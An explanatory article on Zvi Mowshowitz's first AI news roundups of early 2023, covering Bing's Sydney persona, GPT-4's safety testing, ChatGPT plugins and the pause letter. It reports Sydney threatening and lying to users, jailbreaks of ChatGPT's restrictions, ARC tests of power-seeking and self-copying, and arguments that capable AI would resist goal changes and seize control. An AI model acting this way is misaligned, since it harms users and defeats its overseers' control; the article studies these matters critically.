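# Zvi Mowshowitz's first weekly AI roundups, February to March 2023

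## How the weekly roundups began and how they were arranged

In February 2023 the American blogger Zvi Mowshowitz began a numbered series of long posts on artificial intelligence news. The first was "AI #1: Sydney and Bing", and four more followed by the end of March. Each covers about a week and combines links, quotations and screenshots with his comments. Between these roundups he wrote standalone posts, each on a single event or question.

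The roundups began soon after large language models (programs that produce text by predicting what comes next) suddenly gained a mass audience. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and its partner Microsoft added its own chatbot to the Bing search engine in early February 2023.

### The author and his readers

Before the AI roundups, Mowshowitz already had an audience for his blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He had been a professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering and later a trader. From 2020, many readers came to the blog for his posts on Covid-19, which usually appeared weekly. In them he went through case numbers, new studies and health agencies' decisions, guessed at what would happen next, and was often scathing about officials. He had no medical training. He kept most of this method in the AI roundups, which he wrote weekly. He quoted others and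 then commented, and he guessed openly without claiming to be a specialist.

Mowshowitz had written about AI before. At the start of AI #1 he listed five earlier posts, including one on how users got around ChatGPT's restrictions on the day it was released and one on a film about a murderous robot doll. Another discussed "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", in which the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, would probably kill everyone. His argument centers on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Mowshowitz already largely shared Yudkowsky's worry when he began writing about the Bing story.

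He published each roundup on his own blog and reposted it to LessWrong, a public forum on reasoning and AI risk that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The forum's regulars included alignment researchers, programmers and people at the AI laboratories, who knew much more than the newcomers Mowshowitz wanted to reach. On 9 March, the day of AI #3, its other new posts included one on handing alignment research to an AI and a link to a statement of safety views by the AI company Anthropic. In the comments under AI #4, he asked the forum's readers for feedback but reminded them that they were not his main intended audience.

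### A window full of tabs

In mid-February, Microsoft started letting people on its waiting list use the new Bing. On 15 February, in *Bing: "I will not harm you unless you harm me first"*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) was already collecting examples of the chatbot misbehaving. Users called its unruly persona Sydney, which was Microsoft's internal code name for the chatbot.

Mowshowitz said in *AI #1* that he was writing because his browser window of Bing-related tabs had got out of hand, and he included a screenshot of it. He described the post as "an attempt to be a roundup" of Sydney and the past week's AI events. Working from one person's open tabs was a reasonable way to cover a fast-moving story, though it favoured whatever was circulating on Twitter, on LessWrong and in the large newspapers.

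### The posts in order

The five roundups and the main standalone posts on AI from the same weeks are as follows.

- 21 February: "AI #1: Sydney and Bing".
- 1 March: Mowshowitz's *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), a standalone post on savings, careers and having children when one fears that AI may end the world.
- 2 March: "AI #2".
- 9 March: "AI #3", with a reading time of 62 minutes, 55 points and 12 comments on LessWrong.
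- 21 March: "AI #4: Introducing GPT-4", on OpenAI's new model.
- 24 March: "Microsoft Research Paper Claims Sparks of Artificial Intelligence in GPT-4", standalone.
- 27 March: "GPT-4 Plugs In", standalone, on plugins, the connections that let ChatGPT use outside services. Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT plugins*, had noted OpenAI's announcement on 23 March.
- 28 March: a standalone reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued for going ahead with AI development.
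- 30 March: "On the FLI Open Letter", standalone. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, which Zach Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, shared on 29 March, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- 30 March: "AI #5: Level One Bard", named after Google's chatbot.

The roundups' titles carry no dates, but their contents support a date of 21 March for *AI #4*. Mowshowitz headed its opening "Lemon, it's Tuesday" and treated GPT-4 as the previous week's news. OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March, as Willison (2023) recorded that day, and the following Tuesday was the 21st. In *AI #5*, Mowshowitz recalled that Google had opened Bard's waiting list an hour after the previous roundup went out. Google opened that list on 21 March too.

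The roundups were only loosely weekly, with gaps of nine, seven, twelve and nine days between issues. The longest gap was due to a holiday. In *AI #3*, published five days before GPT-4 came out, Mowshowitz told readers that he was leaving that day for four days in Mexico, and joked that the pace of events would surely slow down.

The forum's automatic estimate of the reading time for AI #3 was nearly three times that of the next-longest post listed for 9 March, which was 22 minutes. AI #3 received a respectable 55 points, the sum of members' votes for and against it, but the day's two highest-scoring posts had 173 and 155. The day before, Mowshowitz's "The Kids are Not Okay", a post on teenagers' mental health that was about half as long as AI #3, drew 85 points and 44 comments. People are probably less likely to vote on a post they have not finished. The forum figures also exclude everyone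 who read the roundups on his own blog, where he expected most of his intended audience to be.

### The rules he set himself

Mowshowitz put nine "points of order" before the first item in *AI #1*. In one he spells out the abbreviation AGI, and in another he warns that things change fast. Most of the others are about what he would leave out or how far to trust him.

Mowshowitz planned to limit the roundups mainly by time, leaving out most things that had not come to light in the past week unless they connected directly with something that had. He would mostly leave out technical material, partly because he was not up to date on it, and he would not speculate about future paths to AGI. He planned a section on bad arguments about AI safety, but would include helpful proposals only where they bore directly on the week's events. He would not discuss what readers could do about the danger, "beyond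 not working to make the problem worse".

Mowshowitz wanted people who had never heard of LessWrong to be able to follow, and he apologised to readers who already knew it for explaining so much. He suggested that readers skip around because the post was long, but urged them not to focus on the conclusion. He called himself an amateur, here as everywhere else, and expected people who knew more to correct some of what he wrote. Getting their feedback before publishing was hard because of what he called "speed premium issues", since a roundup loses value with each day spent checking it. He would make some claims without explaining or defending them, but hoped at least to make clear how confident he was in them.

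This warning is fair, but it leaves much of the checking to the reader, and Mowshowitz was writing for newcomers, who were the least able to do it.

Mowshowitz kept some of the rules better than others, and he broke the one-week limit almost at once. *AI #2* included a guide to planning a business with ChatGPT from 9 February, three weeks old by then, and a report from 10 February on the suspension of a Chinese chatbot. *AI #3* included an article from 25 February that he had missed the week before. He marked these older items with their dates, which makes the lapse fairly harmless and helps anyone reconstructing the order of events.

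Mowshowitz's ban on speculation seems to have covered only forecasts of which technical route leads to AGI. He still discussed what might happen after someone reached it. AI #1 has a section headed "Soft Versus Hard Takeoff", about whether AI would surpass human abilities gradually or all at once, and another on the basics of how AI might wipe out everything of value.

Mowshowitz covered technical material mostly in single lines or quotations, but a newcomer needed two terms to follow the argument over what had gone wrong with Bing. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples to change how it responds. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer.

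Mowshowitz had called what readers could do "another question for another day". He addressed one part of it, how to live with the worry, in a standalone post on 1 March. He advised readers to keep making choices that hold their value across many possible futures, such as saving for retirement, and to avoid brittle ones, such as running up large debts. Readers frightened by the roundups could turn to that post, and the roundups could keep to the news.

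### From one long post to a repeatable form

AI #1 had twenty top-level sections. They ran roughly from the Bing story through practical uses and jobs to human extinction, though Mowshowitz did not outline this order for the reader. "In Other AI News This Week" came fifteenth, just before the material on extinction. Several headings that he would use again appeared in some form, including "Mundane Utility", his phrase for the ordinary usefulness of these systems, and "They Took Our Jobs!"

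AI #2 opens with an executive summary of four top updates and the sections that cover them: OpenAI's 90% price cut for developers using ChatGPT (section 9), Elon Musk's plan for a new AI company (section 20), an OpenAI statement on its plans for AGI (section 19), and obstacles to language models in China (section 5). A few paragraphs of opinion follow, so a reader short of time could get the week's main events and Mowshowitz's view of them without reading further. He thought the Chinese news was good, because it might make the race between countries less intense, and he begged Musk to stop.

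After the summary, Mowshowitz divided the post into three parts. Sections 2 to 9 covered near-term developments and their practical consequences, including prices, products and what people were doing with chatbots. Sections 10 to 20 covered longer-term questions and, in his words, "the danger that all value in the universe will be destroyed". The last two sections held miscellaneous news and jokes. Someone who wanted to use ChatGPT at work could stop at section 9, an alignment researcher could start at section 10, and readers tired of arguments about doom could skip sections 10 to 20.

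Readers needed the links in the table of contents to jump between sections, but the links failed for some readers of AI #1. Mowshowitz thought the Safari browser was the cause. He opened AI #2 by admitting that he had no quick fix.

The sorting was rough. Musk's new company was business news, but it went into the long-term part, under the heading "The Worst Possible Thing You Can Do", because Mowshowitz cared about it as a step towards disaster. Fake videos of politicians also went there, although they were a problem for the next election. Two of the four top updates in AI #2 were in the long-term part, so readers who skipped it would learn of them only from the executive summary.

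A week later Mowshowitz wrote that the structure was "getting settled". He moved the miscellaneous news into the near-term part and left only the jokes, under "The Lighter Side", at the end. He conceded that the line between the two main parts was fuzzy. His example was the Waluigi Effect, the idea that training a chatbot towards one character makes its opposite easier to bring out. The idea helped to explain what Sydney was doing at the time and was also a reason to worry about later systems. He put it last in the near-term part and called it the most important item of the week.

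His own descriptions of each issue make it possible to count how he divided the sections.

| Issue | Numbered sections | Opening matter | Near-term | Long-term danger and safety | Closing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI #2 | 22 | 1 | 8 | 11 | 2 |
| AI #3 | 26 | 1 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| AI #4 | 33 | 3 | 16 | 13 | 1 |
| AI #5 | 31 | 1 | 22 | 7 | 1 |

The long-term part went from half of the sections in AI #2 to fewer than a quarter in AI #5, though sections vary greatly in length, so these are not shares of the text. AI #4 interrupts the trend because Mowshowitz rearranged that issue around GPT-4 and put four sections on the model's safety directly after the one on its release. Part of the decline probably reflects the many new products in March, but he had also planned some of it. In AI #3 he said that he had answered most of the classic bad arguments against worrying about AI, that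 new entries should come more slowly, and that he meant to turn the collection into a numbered list he could refer back to.

He also planned to publish his summary of the Waluigi Effect separately once he was happy with it, and he asked readers which other sections they wanted to link to on their own. He worried about length, and wrote that if the pace kept up he would have to "make some deeper cuts". Standalone posts covered some of the material instead. He published four between 24 and 30 March, and in AI #5 he gave the pause letter one line and a link to what he had written about it earlier that day.

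## Compiling the first issue: Sydney and Bing

Mowshowitz began *AI #1* with examples of users' conversations with Bing, most of which the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had collected in a LessWrong post titled "Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned". Mowshowitz shortened them, tried to make them easier to read, and pointed readers to Hubinger's post for the full text.

### The conversations

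Mowshowitz thought it all started with Marvin von Hagen, who had tweeted the chatbot's confidential rules. Bing called him a potential threat and wrote that its rules were more important than not harming him. Another user asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing nearby. Bing replied that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and added, "You have not been a good user." It also told a man named Adam that it always remembered him. When he challenged this, it produced summaries of supposed chats from Halloween and Christmas, well before he could have had any.

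Mowshowitz pointed out where users had provoked Bing's replies. One user had been hostile and had lied about having superpowers. In a chat that The Verge published, Bing claimed to have spied on Microsoft's developers through their webcams, and Mowshowitz thought the user had clearly primed it. He also advised readers that when someone asks a text predictor how it feels, they shouldn't take the answer too seriously. People mostly post the conversations that startle them, so a collection like this cannot show how often Bing misbehaved.

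The longest example was Bing's conversation with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times. Mollman (2023) recounted that the newspaper put the story on its front page. Mowshowitz went through the transcript almost prompt by prompt. Roose asked about a "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the hidden part of a personality, and Bing described one. He asked what destructive acts would satisfy it, and Bing wrote a list that then vanished from the screen. He got a similar list by asking hypothetically. When the replies turned hostile, he switched to friendly questions and then asked for a secret. Bing said it was in love with him. Asked for the names of low-level employees on the project, it gave Alice, Bob and Carol, the stock characters of cryptography textbooks. Mowshowitz thought Bing's description of its shadow self was a very good response to the prompt, and that Roose had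 handled Bing just as reporters handle human sources.

The Associated Press had its own long conversation, in which Bing compared the reporter to Hitler and claimed to have evidence tying the reporter to a murder in the 1990s. The AP described the exchange and quoted parts of it. Mowshowitz ruled that the Times had won "hands down" because it shared the full transcript. He did not elaborate, but his reading of the Roose conversation depends on seeing what Roose typed before each alarming reply, which a description can easily leave out. Bloomberg likened the chatbot's behaviour to a psychopath's and wrote that it had described a split personality with a shadow self called Venom. Venom came from a conversation with the writer of the business newsletter Stratechery, who had asked Sydney to imagine an AI that was its opposite.

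Microsoft reacted by limiting chats to five turns per session and fifty per day, with a turn being one question and one reply. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) dates the change to 17 February. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could confuse the model. It added that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had fifty or more messages.

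Mowshowitz expected the five-turn limit to prevent the strangest exchanges but also to hamper real research, because users would keep losing the context. He suspected that the daily limit was equally about saving money. According to Digital Trends, Microsoft raised the daily limit to 100 on 24 February, then allowed ten turns per session and 120 per day on 8 March.

### Gwern Branwen's explanation

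Mowshowitz thought Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, was better placed than he was to explain why Microsoft had released a product in this state, and he quoted Branwen's long comment in full. Branwen asked how Sydney could be so different from ChatGPT when both used OpenAI's technology.

Branwen started with what Microsoft probably had to work with. Microsoft and OpenAI were allies but shared as little as they could, so OpenAI might have supplied a trained model but withheld ChatGPT's training data, RLHF code and costly human feedback. Microsoft had said that the Bing model was more powerful than ChatGPT. Users found it faster, and it repeated itself as models without RLHF tend to. GPT-4 was also rumoured to be close to release, so Branwen concluded that Bing was probably running some version of it.

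ChatGPT had been out for only about two and a half months, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wanted to beat Google to a search chatbot. Branwen also argued that nobody could build a full RLHF system and fit it into Bing in that time, whereas fine-tuning is easy. Engineers in a hurry would have fine-tuned the model on whatever sample dialogues they had. Some of these contained the name Sydney and a date in 2022, which would explain why both kept reappearing.

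Branwen compared ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF, to a "slavish bureaucrat". A model that has only been fine-tuned on dialogue instead continues whatever conversation it is given, imitating the sort of person who might plausibly be speaking. It will usually be polite to a polite user, and may carry on a fight that the user starts. Each strange reply becomes part of the text the model is continuing, so the strangeness builds up, whereas ChatGPT tended to return to normal. Branwen called shortening the chats a crude hack to avoid this problem.

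Live web search made the problem worse. Users were posting Sydney's wildest replies, and news sites were repeating them. When someone asked the chatbot about itself, the search results could put this material into the prompt, and the model would continue in character. Branwen expected the persona to survive any repair, because later models would train on the same articles and screenshots.

Mowshowitz put "the bulk of the probability" on this explanation. He also linked to possibilities raised by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, and said that all of them were real and none were acceptable. He partly accepted the defence that nobody could have found these problems in a laboratory, since no hired team can match the whole internet, but he thought Microsoft could have tested far better. On 19 February, Willison (2023) linked to Branwen's comment and said it fitted some of his own suspicions.

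### What came out later about the model

Branwen was right about GPT-4. GeekWire reported that on 14 March, the day OpenAI announced the model, Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi wrote that users of the Bing preview had already been using an early version of it.

He was also right that search results went into the prompt. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an account of its safety work last updated in April, explains that the model received the user's message, the recent conversation, a set of standing instructions and the top search results. So the feedback he described was possible, but nobody has shown how much of the behaviour it caused. The feedback is consistent with the threats against von Hagen, who had written about Sydney online. The leftover 2022 date is a likelier cause of the quarrel over *Avatar*, which the feedback does little to explain.

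The evidence on whether Microsoft rushed Bing is mixed. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* relays a Wall Street Journal finding that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to slow down, warning that an inadequately trained model could give users bizarre answers. But Microsoft had the model for much longer than two and a half months. It says it first tested GPT-4 with OpenAI in late summer 2022. A New Yorker investigation in April 2026 found that Microsoft had also tried GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without clearance from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 there and then confirmed it, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Branwen had acknowledged in a footnote that the timeline might be closer to six months, but said this was still short for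 RLHF.

The name Sydney was even older. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models. That makes it more plausible that engineers had old Sydney dialogues available to use.

Whether Microsoft used RLHF remains unsettled. The Journal described a version of GPT-4 released without further training, which supports Branwen's idea, but a later New Yorker article on the partnership mentioned RLHF. Sydney did not behave like ChatGPT, but it could still have had a little RLHF, or RLHF done badly. So Mowshowitz's bet looks good on the model and the role of search, but unproven on the training, which was the most distinctive part of Branwen's idea.

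### Whether a threat is misalignment

Partway through Branwen's comment, Mowshowitz turned to John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who disputed the premise of Hubinger's title. Wentworth argued that the literal meaning of a model's output need not match anything going on inside the model. A model can write that it is thinking about ways to kill someone without any part of its computation planning a killing. Similarly, a sentence about its rules does not show that it has rules or would defend them. Wentworth considered an output misaligned if it actually causes harm or if the system has optimised it to cause harm. On this view, most of Hubinger's examples looked dramatically misaligned but involved little harm.

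Mowshowitz agreed with Wentworth on this point and applied the same reasoning to Branwen, who had cited Anthropic research as a possible reason for Sydney's viciousness towards anyone who threatened it. Mowshowitz read the paper as finding that larger models more often *express* a desire for things like resources, which is very different from pursuing them.

Wentworth argues convincingly that Sydney's threats show almost nothing about its plans. His argument is weaker as a verdict on alignment, because Microsoft wanted a helpful search assistant and got one that insulted its users. Whatever was happening inside the system, the company had failed to make it do what it intended. A LessWrong commenter who had read the post in February made this point later, and complained that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had ever explained what went wrong.

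As a user, Mowshowitz cared more about Bing's false answers than its hostility. He could restart a chat that went wrong, but he would have to verify every fact. He cited a test in which 7 of Bing's 15 answers about recent news contained inaccurate information. He also checked whether people could get Bing to make racist statements, because its makers were trying hardest to prevent them, and found that people could. This is a better test of Microsoft's control over Bing than the threats are, because Microsoft clearly wanted to prevent racist statements.

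### A warning, or the start of a race

Under the heading "Hopium Floats", Mowshowitz asked whether the Bing episode might be the best case. He usually feared that AI systems would appear to do what people asked until they were capable enough to take control, when it would be too late to respond. Bing had frightened ordinary people while it was still "Mostly Harmless". If it had somehow begun hunting down users, Microsoft could have switched it off. With luck, developers would learn from the scare how poorly they understood their systems, and it would draw in people who could later work on the harder problems.

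Mowshowitz weighed this against the money and talent that ChatGPT and Bing were drawing into AI development. He thought the resulting race would probably make AGI arrive sooner and go worse, and he called this "deeply horrendous". Nadella had said he was most excited about starting a new race. Mowshowitz also worried that companies would respond with precautions that hid the symptoms, making later warnings harder to see, and that the people responsible would believe things were fine because their jobs depended on believing it. If Microsoft got away with the launch, others might take it as a precedent.

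He never settled which effect was larger. He wanted the market to punish companies that released untested systems, but the figures he gave were discouraging. Microsoft's shares fell from a high of $272 on 14 February to $258 on the 17th, but they were still up 11% for the month, against 1% for Google. (He disclosed that he owned both.) The quick loosening of the chat limits does not settle the question either. Mehdi credited it to steady engineering progress, and he may have been right, but the limits had only kept users away from the conditions in which the model failed.

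Mowshowitz also sketched how something no smarter than Sydney might end up in charge. If a search engine favored its admirers, people and companies would flatter it in public and then shun its critics, until nobody dared to restrain it. He thought this very unlikely and believed the real danger lay elsewhere, but he used the scenario to illustrate how much damage a text predictor could do with people's help.

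### Why he expected AGI to be fatal

Mowshowitz wrote that he lacked the space and skill to justify his view fully, and he linked to longer treatments by Yudkowsky and others. The main items on his list are below.

1. AGI is physically possible and might arrive soon. He expected it later than most people he knew who shared his worries, and much sooner than people who were not paying attention.
2. An AGI of any design could have any final goal. This is the orthogonality thesis.
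3. A capable system that plans how to reach its goal will, almost whatever the goal is, try to preserve itself, stop people from changing the goal, and gain resources and power. This is instrumental convergence.
4. By default, then, a sufficiently capable AGI kills everyone.
5. Preventing this is extremely hard, because almost none of the possible AGIs are safe and nobody hits such a small target by accident.
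6. There is only one try, since people could not stop such a system once it was able to act.

He also saw a social problem in people arguing about who should control AGI, which he compared to monkeys fighting over a poisoned banana. He added that the more groups race for AGI, the less care any of them can take.

The argument depends most on the fifth step. Orthogonality shows only that a dangerous goal is possible. Concluding that death is nearly certain also requires believing that the training people actually use will almost never produce a tolerable goal, which Mowshowitz asserts with a comparison to aiming a rocket at the moon. Someone who thinks that training on human writing and human feedback greatly narrows the possibilities could accept the second and third steps and still be fairly hopeful. Sydney does not settle this disagreement, because it showed that a company could ship a model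 it did not control but, by Wentworth's argument, showed nothing about a system with goals of its own.

### The cost of delay

The longest argument in the LessWrong comments began with a reader who thought that Mowshowitz had ignored the harm of delaying AI. The reader wrote that if AI turns out to be controllable, it could soon defeat ageing, so each year of delay condemns 1.6% of the world's population to die. The reader later admitted that the figure was wrong (about 0.8% of people die each year) but held that the argument worked with any number, because those deaths are certain and an AI catastrophe is not.

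One person replied that delay would be a horrible idea if the chance of losing control were low and clearly right if it were high. They also argued that governments should have prepared for a pandemic before 2019 even though the benefit was uncertain. Somebody else objected that delay makes sense only if the extra time improves the odds. The response was that even a few more days of life for everyone are worth having.

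If we count only people now alive and assume that controllable AI would end death as soon as it arrived, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.8 percentage points. For anyone who puts the danger as high as Mowshowitz did, that threshold is easy to meet, provided that alignment research makes progress in the extra year.

The first reader doubted that it would, because researchers might need to build real AGIs and watch them fail. The reader also thought early AGIs would be safe anyway, because they would do one task at a time and then have their memory wiped. Another commenter replied that the danger was that such systems would help people build worse ones faster.

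### What he told readers to do

Mowshowitz knew of no viable plan. He mainly asked readers not to make things worse. He wanted them to avoid working on AI capabilities and to try to talk others out of it, if possible by offering attractive alternatives. He thought most people who did such work in the name of safety were fooling themselves. He believed he knew some fairly simple ways to reduce Bing's false answers, but followed his own advice and did not share them in case they worked.

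He thought it was worth trying to understand existing models, as long as this did not become an excuse for building competitive new ones. He also argued at length for more housing, economic growth and support for families, because people think better when they have some hope for the future.

Mowshowitz expected little from regulation because he thought the rules most likely to pass would miss the real issues. He remarked that he had not used the word regulation anywhere else in the post. His advice to anyone considering violence was "don't".

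## Following GPT-4, plugins and the pause letter

In February, Mowshowitz expected little from regulation, which meant a lot depended on how careful the AI companies chose to be. On 24 February, three days after *AI #1*, OpenAI published a statement in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was becoming more cautious as its systems came closer to AGI. By the end of March, OpenAI had released GPT-4 and begun connecting ChatGPT to other companies' software. Mowshowitz's posts from these weeks in effect tracked whether the company was being as cautious as Altman had said.

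### What OpenAI promised

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman set out a plan for OpenAI to release systems as they grew more powerful and learn from running them in the real world, which would give people and institutions time to adjust. He thought planning in a vacuum was very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's CEO says governments should be aware of AI training*).

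In *AI #2*, Mowshowitz quoted Altman's statement at length, called it a pleasant surprise and told readers to read all of it. He especially liked Altman's pledge to "operate as if these risks are existential", meaning that they could end humanity, and he thought at least one big rival did not understand this. Altman also supported independent audits before new releases, public standards for when to stop a training run, and letting governments see into the largest runs. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns and promised in its charter to help a safety-minded rival that was close to AGI instead of racing it. Mowshowitz also approved of these commitments, but said that charters and profit limits "have a way of changing".

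Mowshowitz had three objections to learning by deployment. First, each release speeds up work on AGI and encourages rivals to race. Second, a company that learns from today's systems will settle on safety methods that suit them, and he expected most of those methods to fail on stronger ones. Third, the company would eventually release a system that was dangerous if its safety methods failed, and he expected them to fail at exactly that point, probably without anyone noticing right away. The company would then have had only one chance to get it right, which is what Altman wanted to avoid.

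Altman's plan looks sensible if AI improves gradually, because methods that worked on one system then have a decent chance of working on the next. Mowshowitz assumed there would be a sudden jump at some point but didn't argue for it here. He did not think ChatGPT, Sydney or the still unreleased GPT-4 was near the dangerous point, but he worried that a company that makes its money from frequent releases would get into the habit and find it hard to stop.

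He also thought the timing of outside review mattered. Review might work if the reviewers could stop a company before it trained a system, and the company listened. Once a dangerous AGI existed, he thought even letting people try it out to evaluate it would probably be too late.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), compared Altman's position to an oil company's promise to behave well once climate change becomes a real threat. Mowshowitz quoted the comparison and said it was fully compatible with his own view. The comparison is fair because Altman had given no measure of how close a system was to AGI, and without one it is hard to hold OpenAI to a promise to become more cautious.

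Mowshowitz predicted that OpenAI and Microsoft would charge ahead anyway. He expected them to worry mostly about the kinds of problems ChatGPT and Sydney had already shown, and not to seriously pursue any safety plan that might work when it mattered. He added that he hoped he was wrong.

### GPT-4 as a rehearsal

OpenAI released GPT-4 twelve days later. In *AI #4*, Mowshowitz went through the announcement and then the safety documentation, quoting long passages and responding to each.

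GPT-4 impressed Mowshowitz. It passed many exams meant for people, understood images, made fewer false statements than its predecessor, and could take in about half of one of his roundups at once. His long list of examples included a midterm set by the economist Bryan Caplan, on which ChatGPT had earned a D and GPT-4 got an A. He also relayed a warning from Arvind Narayanan, who had found that GPT-4 did well on coding problems from before 5 September 2021 and badly on those from after 12 September. Its training data ended that month, so it was probably matching many of the older problems to things it had already seen. In *AI #5*, Mowshowitz made a similar point, that some questions on Caplan's exam closely resembled material GPT-4 would have trained on. He still thought Caplan, who had bet against an AI doing this well by 2029, should have paid less attention to the D and more to the fact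 that a chatbot could pass at all.

Two charts in OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed that the model's confidence in its answers matched how often it was right before RLHF, but much less closely afterwards. Mowshowitz noticed that the errors resembled those people make when estimating probabilities. He suggested testing whether RLHF also gave models other human biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, and predicted that it would.

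OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. Mowshowitz joked that fun was down 82%. Users could still get around the restrictions, and he thought they always would unless somebody found an unexpected new method. He therefore did not believe this approach could make a model safe in any meaningful sense.

He was more generous about OpenAI's work on predictable training. The company had forecast some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Mowshowitz took this to mean that OpenAI had given up some capability to make the results more predictable, and he called that a real kind of safety. OpenAI gave a simpler reason, that it wasn't feasible to keep adjusting a training run of that size by trial and error. Mowshowitz allowed that the motive might have been purely practical,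 but still thought the habit was good.

The safety documentation was a "system card", which described the model's risks and what OpenAI had done about them. More than 50 outside experts had helped. One group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examined whether GPT-4 could act on its own to gain resources and copy itself. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not yet do so. Mowshowitz objected to the word "probably". He accepted that nobody can reduce the chance to zero, but wanted at least "almost certainly" before a company released anything.

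He found two weaknesses in the test. ARC could not fine-tune the model, although he was sure that an outsider would eventually fine-tune it to seek power. OpenAI had also improved the model after ARC examined it, so nobody had tested the version released to the public. He then quoted John Wentworth, who argued that a company should refuse to release a model slightly before it can fully pass such a test, because once it can, the right time to stop has probably gone by. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, described the evaluations as practice for later ones, and Mowshowitz agreed. He called the effort the "first serious rehearsal" and was very pleased that it had happened, but said it would have been entirely inadequate if GPT-4 had actually been dangerous.

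OpenAI had also asked forecasters how the way it released the model might affect the race between companies. They predicted that waiting another six months or announcing the model more quietly would slow the race. OpenAI doubted that a quieter announcement would help much, and it released the model without the extra delay. Mowshowitz gave the company credit for asking, but retold the episode as a short comic dialogue in which OpenAI asks for advice and then apologetically declines it.

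In mid-March, OpenAI's record on Altman's promise was mixed. The company had spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, which was more caution than Mowshowitz had led readers to expect. It then decided against a further delay that its own forecasters thought would help.

### Plugins, nine days later

OpenAI announced plugins on 23 March. To make one, a developer wrote a description of an online service and how to call it. When a user turned the plugin on, ChatGPT received that description along with the conversation and could then send requests to the service and use the results. The first partners included Expedia for travel, Instacart for groceries, Wolfram for mathematics and Zapier, which links a person's accounts. OpenAI itself supplied a web browser and a tool for running Python code. ChatGPT could now look up events after September 2021 and take actions through other services.

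Mowshowitz (2023), in *GPT-4 Plugs In*, expected plugins to be enormously useful. Under the sarcastic heading "So, About That Commitment To Safety and Moving Slowly And All That", he argued that giving a model direct access to the internet and other software was about the least safe option available, and that Zapier would open up people's private information too. OpenAI had limited its browser to fetching pages, so it could not submit forms, and had cut the code tool off from the internet. He accepted that these were real restrictions but pointed out that a user could get around them with a different plugin.

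OpenAI said its testers had found ways for plugins without safeguards to send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse information. Mowshowitz thought this meant they had found plenty of problems while looking for the wrong kind. His quotation leaves out the next sentence, in which OpenAI said the findings had also informed its decision to open plugins gradually, starting with a small group from a waiting list. A gradual start doesn't answer his main complaint, but he should have mentioned it in a post about whether OpenAI was moving slowly.

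In the second half of the post, Mowshowitz argued against himself. Developers could already write programs that sent GPT's output to other software and fed the results back in. If GPT-4 was dangerous when connected to everything, that danger had existed before plugins. He then gave four ways in which they might still add risk:

- People who cannot program could now use such connections, and would trust them more.
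- Developers would build many more of them, because building one was easier and the audience was larger.
- Everyone might get into bad habits.
- OpenAI could train the model itself to use plugins well, a point he added after a reader corrected him.

He concluded that plugins were a huge change for users but probably didn't fundamentally change what the model could do. This makes the charge of broken promises weaker than it appears in the jokes. The bad habits are the most serious item on his list because they were his worry in *AI #2*. OpenAI had asked ARC whether the model could act on its own in the world, and nine days after releasing the model, the company announced new ways for it to do so. Mowshowitz made this connection a few days later in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, writing that if GPT-4 was dangerous at all, it would be because of what people attached to it.

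A LessWrong reader who had felt more hopeful after learning about the GPT-4 safety work commented that plugins were the exact opposite of what they had expected from OpenAI. Others were less sure that Mowshowitz was drawing the right lesson. One argued that if companies were going to do this anyway, it was better for the models to be badly broken and fail in public "now while stakes are low". Another replied that OpenAI already knew as much as the public was likely to learn, and had gone ahead regardless. A run of minor harms might even lead people to underestimate the danger by getting them used to privacy breaches and petty attacks.

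Another commenter blamed the safety advocates. For years they had argued, persuasively in this commenter's view, that nobody could keep a superintelligent AI in a sealed "box". Developers had concluded that boxing was not worth the trouble, and the advocates were now shocked to see GPT connected to the internet, though "no one ever said 'this needs to happen'" about isolation. A third person recalled proposing to study AI in isolation the year before and hearing from worried safety people that it would gain only a little time. Someone else thought OpenAI would probably have resisted the idea whatever anyone said. That person may be right, but the criticism still partly applies to Mowshowitz, who had spent *AI #2* explaining why safety methods for weaker systems would fail later on, because isolation could have been worth demanding for GPT-4 even if it was sure to fail against a superintelligence.

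### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, quoted OpenAI in its open letter. Altman had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit the growth of computing power used for them. The institute responded, "We agree. That point is now."

The Future of Life Institute wanted a six-month pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose it. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules that outsiders could audit. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI. In *FAQs about FLI's Open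 Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it stressed that it was not asking anyone to stop all AI research or withdraw systems already on the market.

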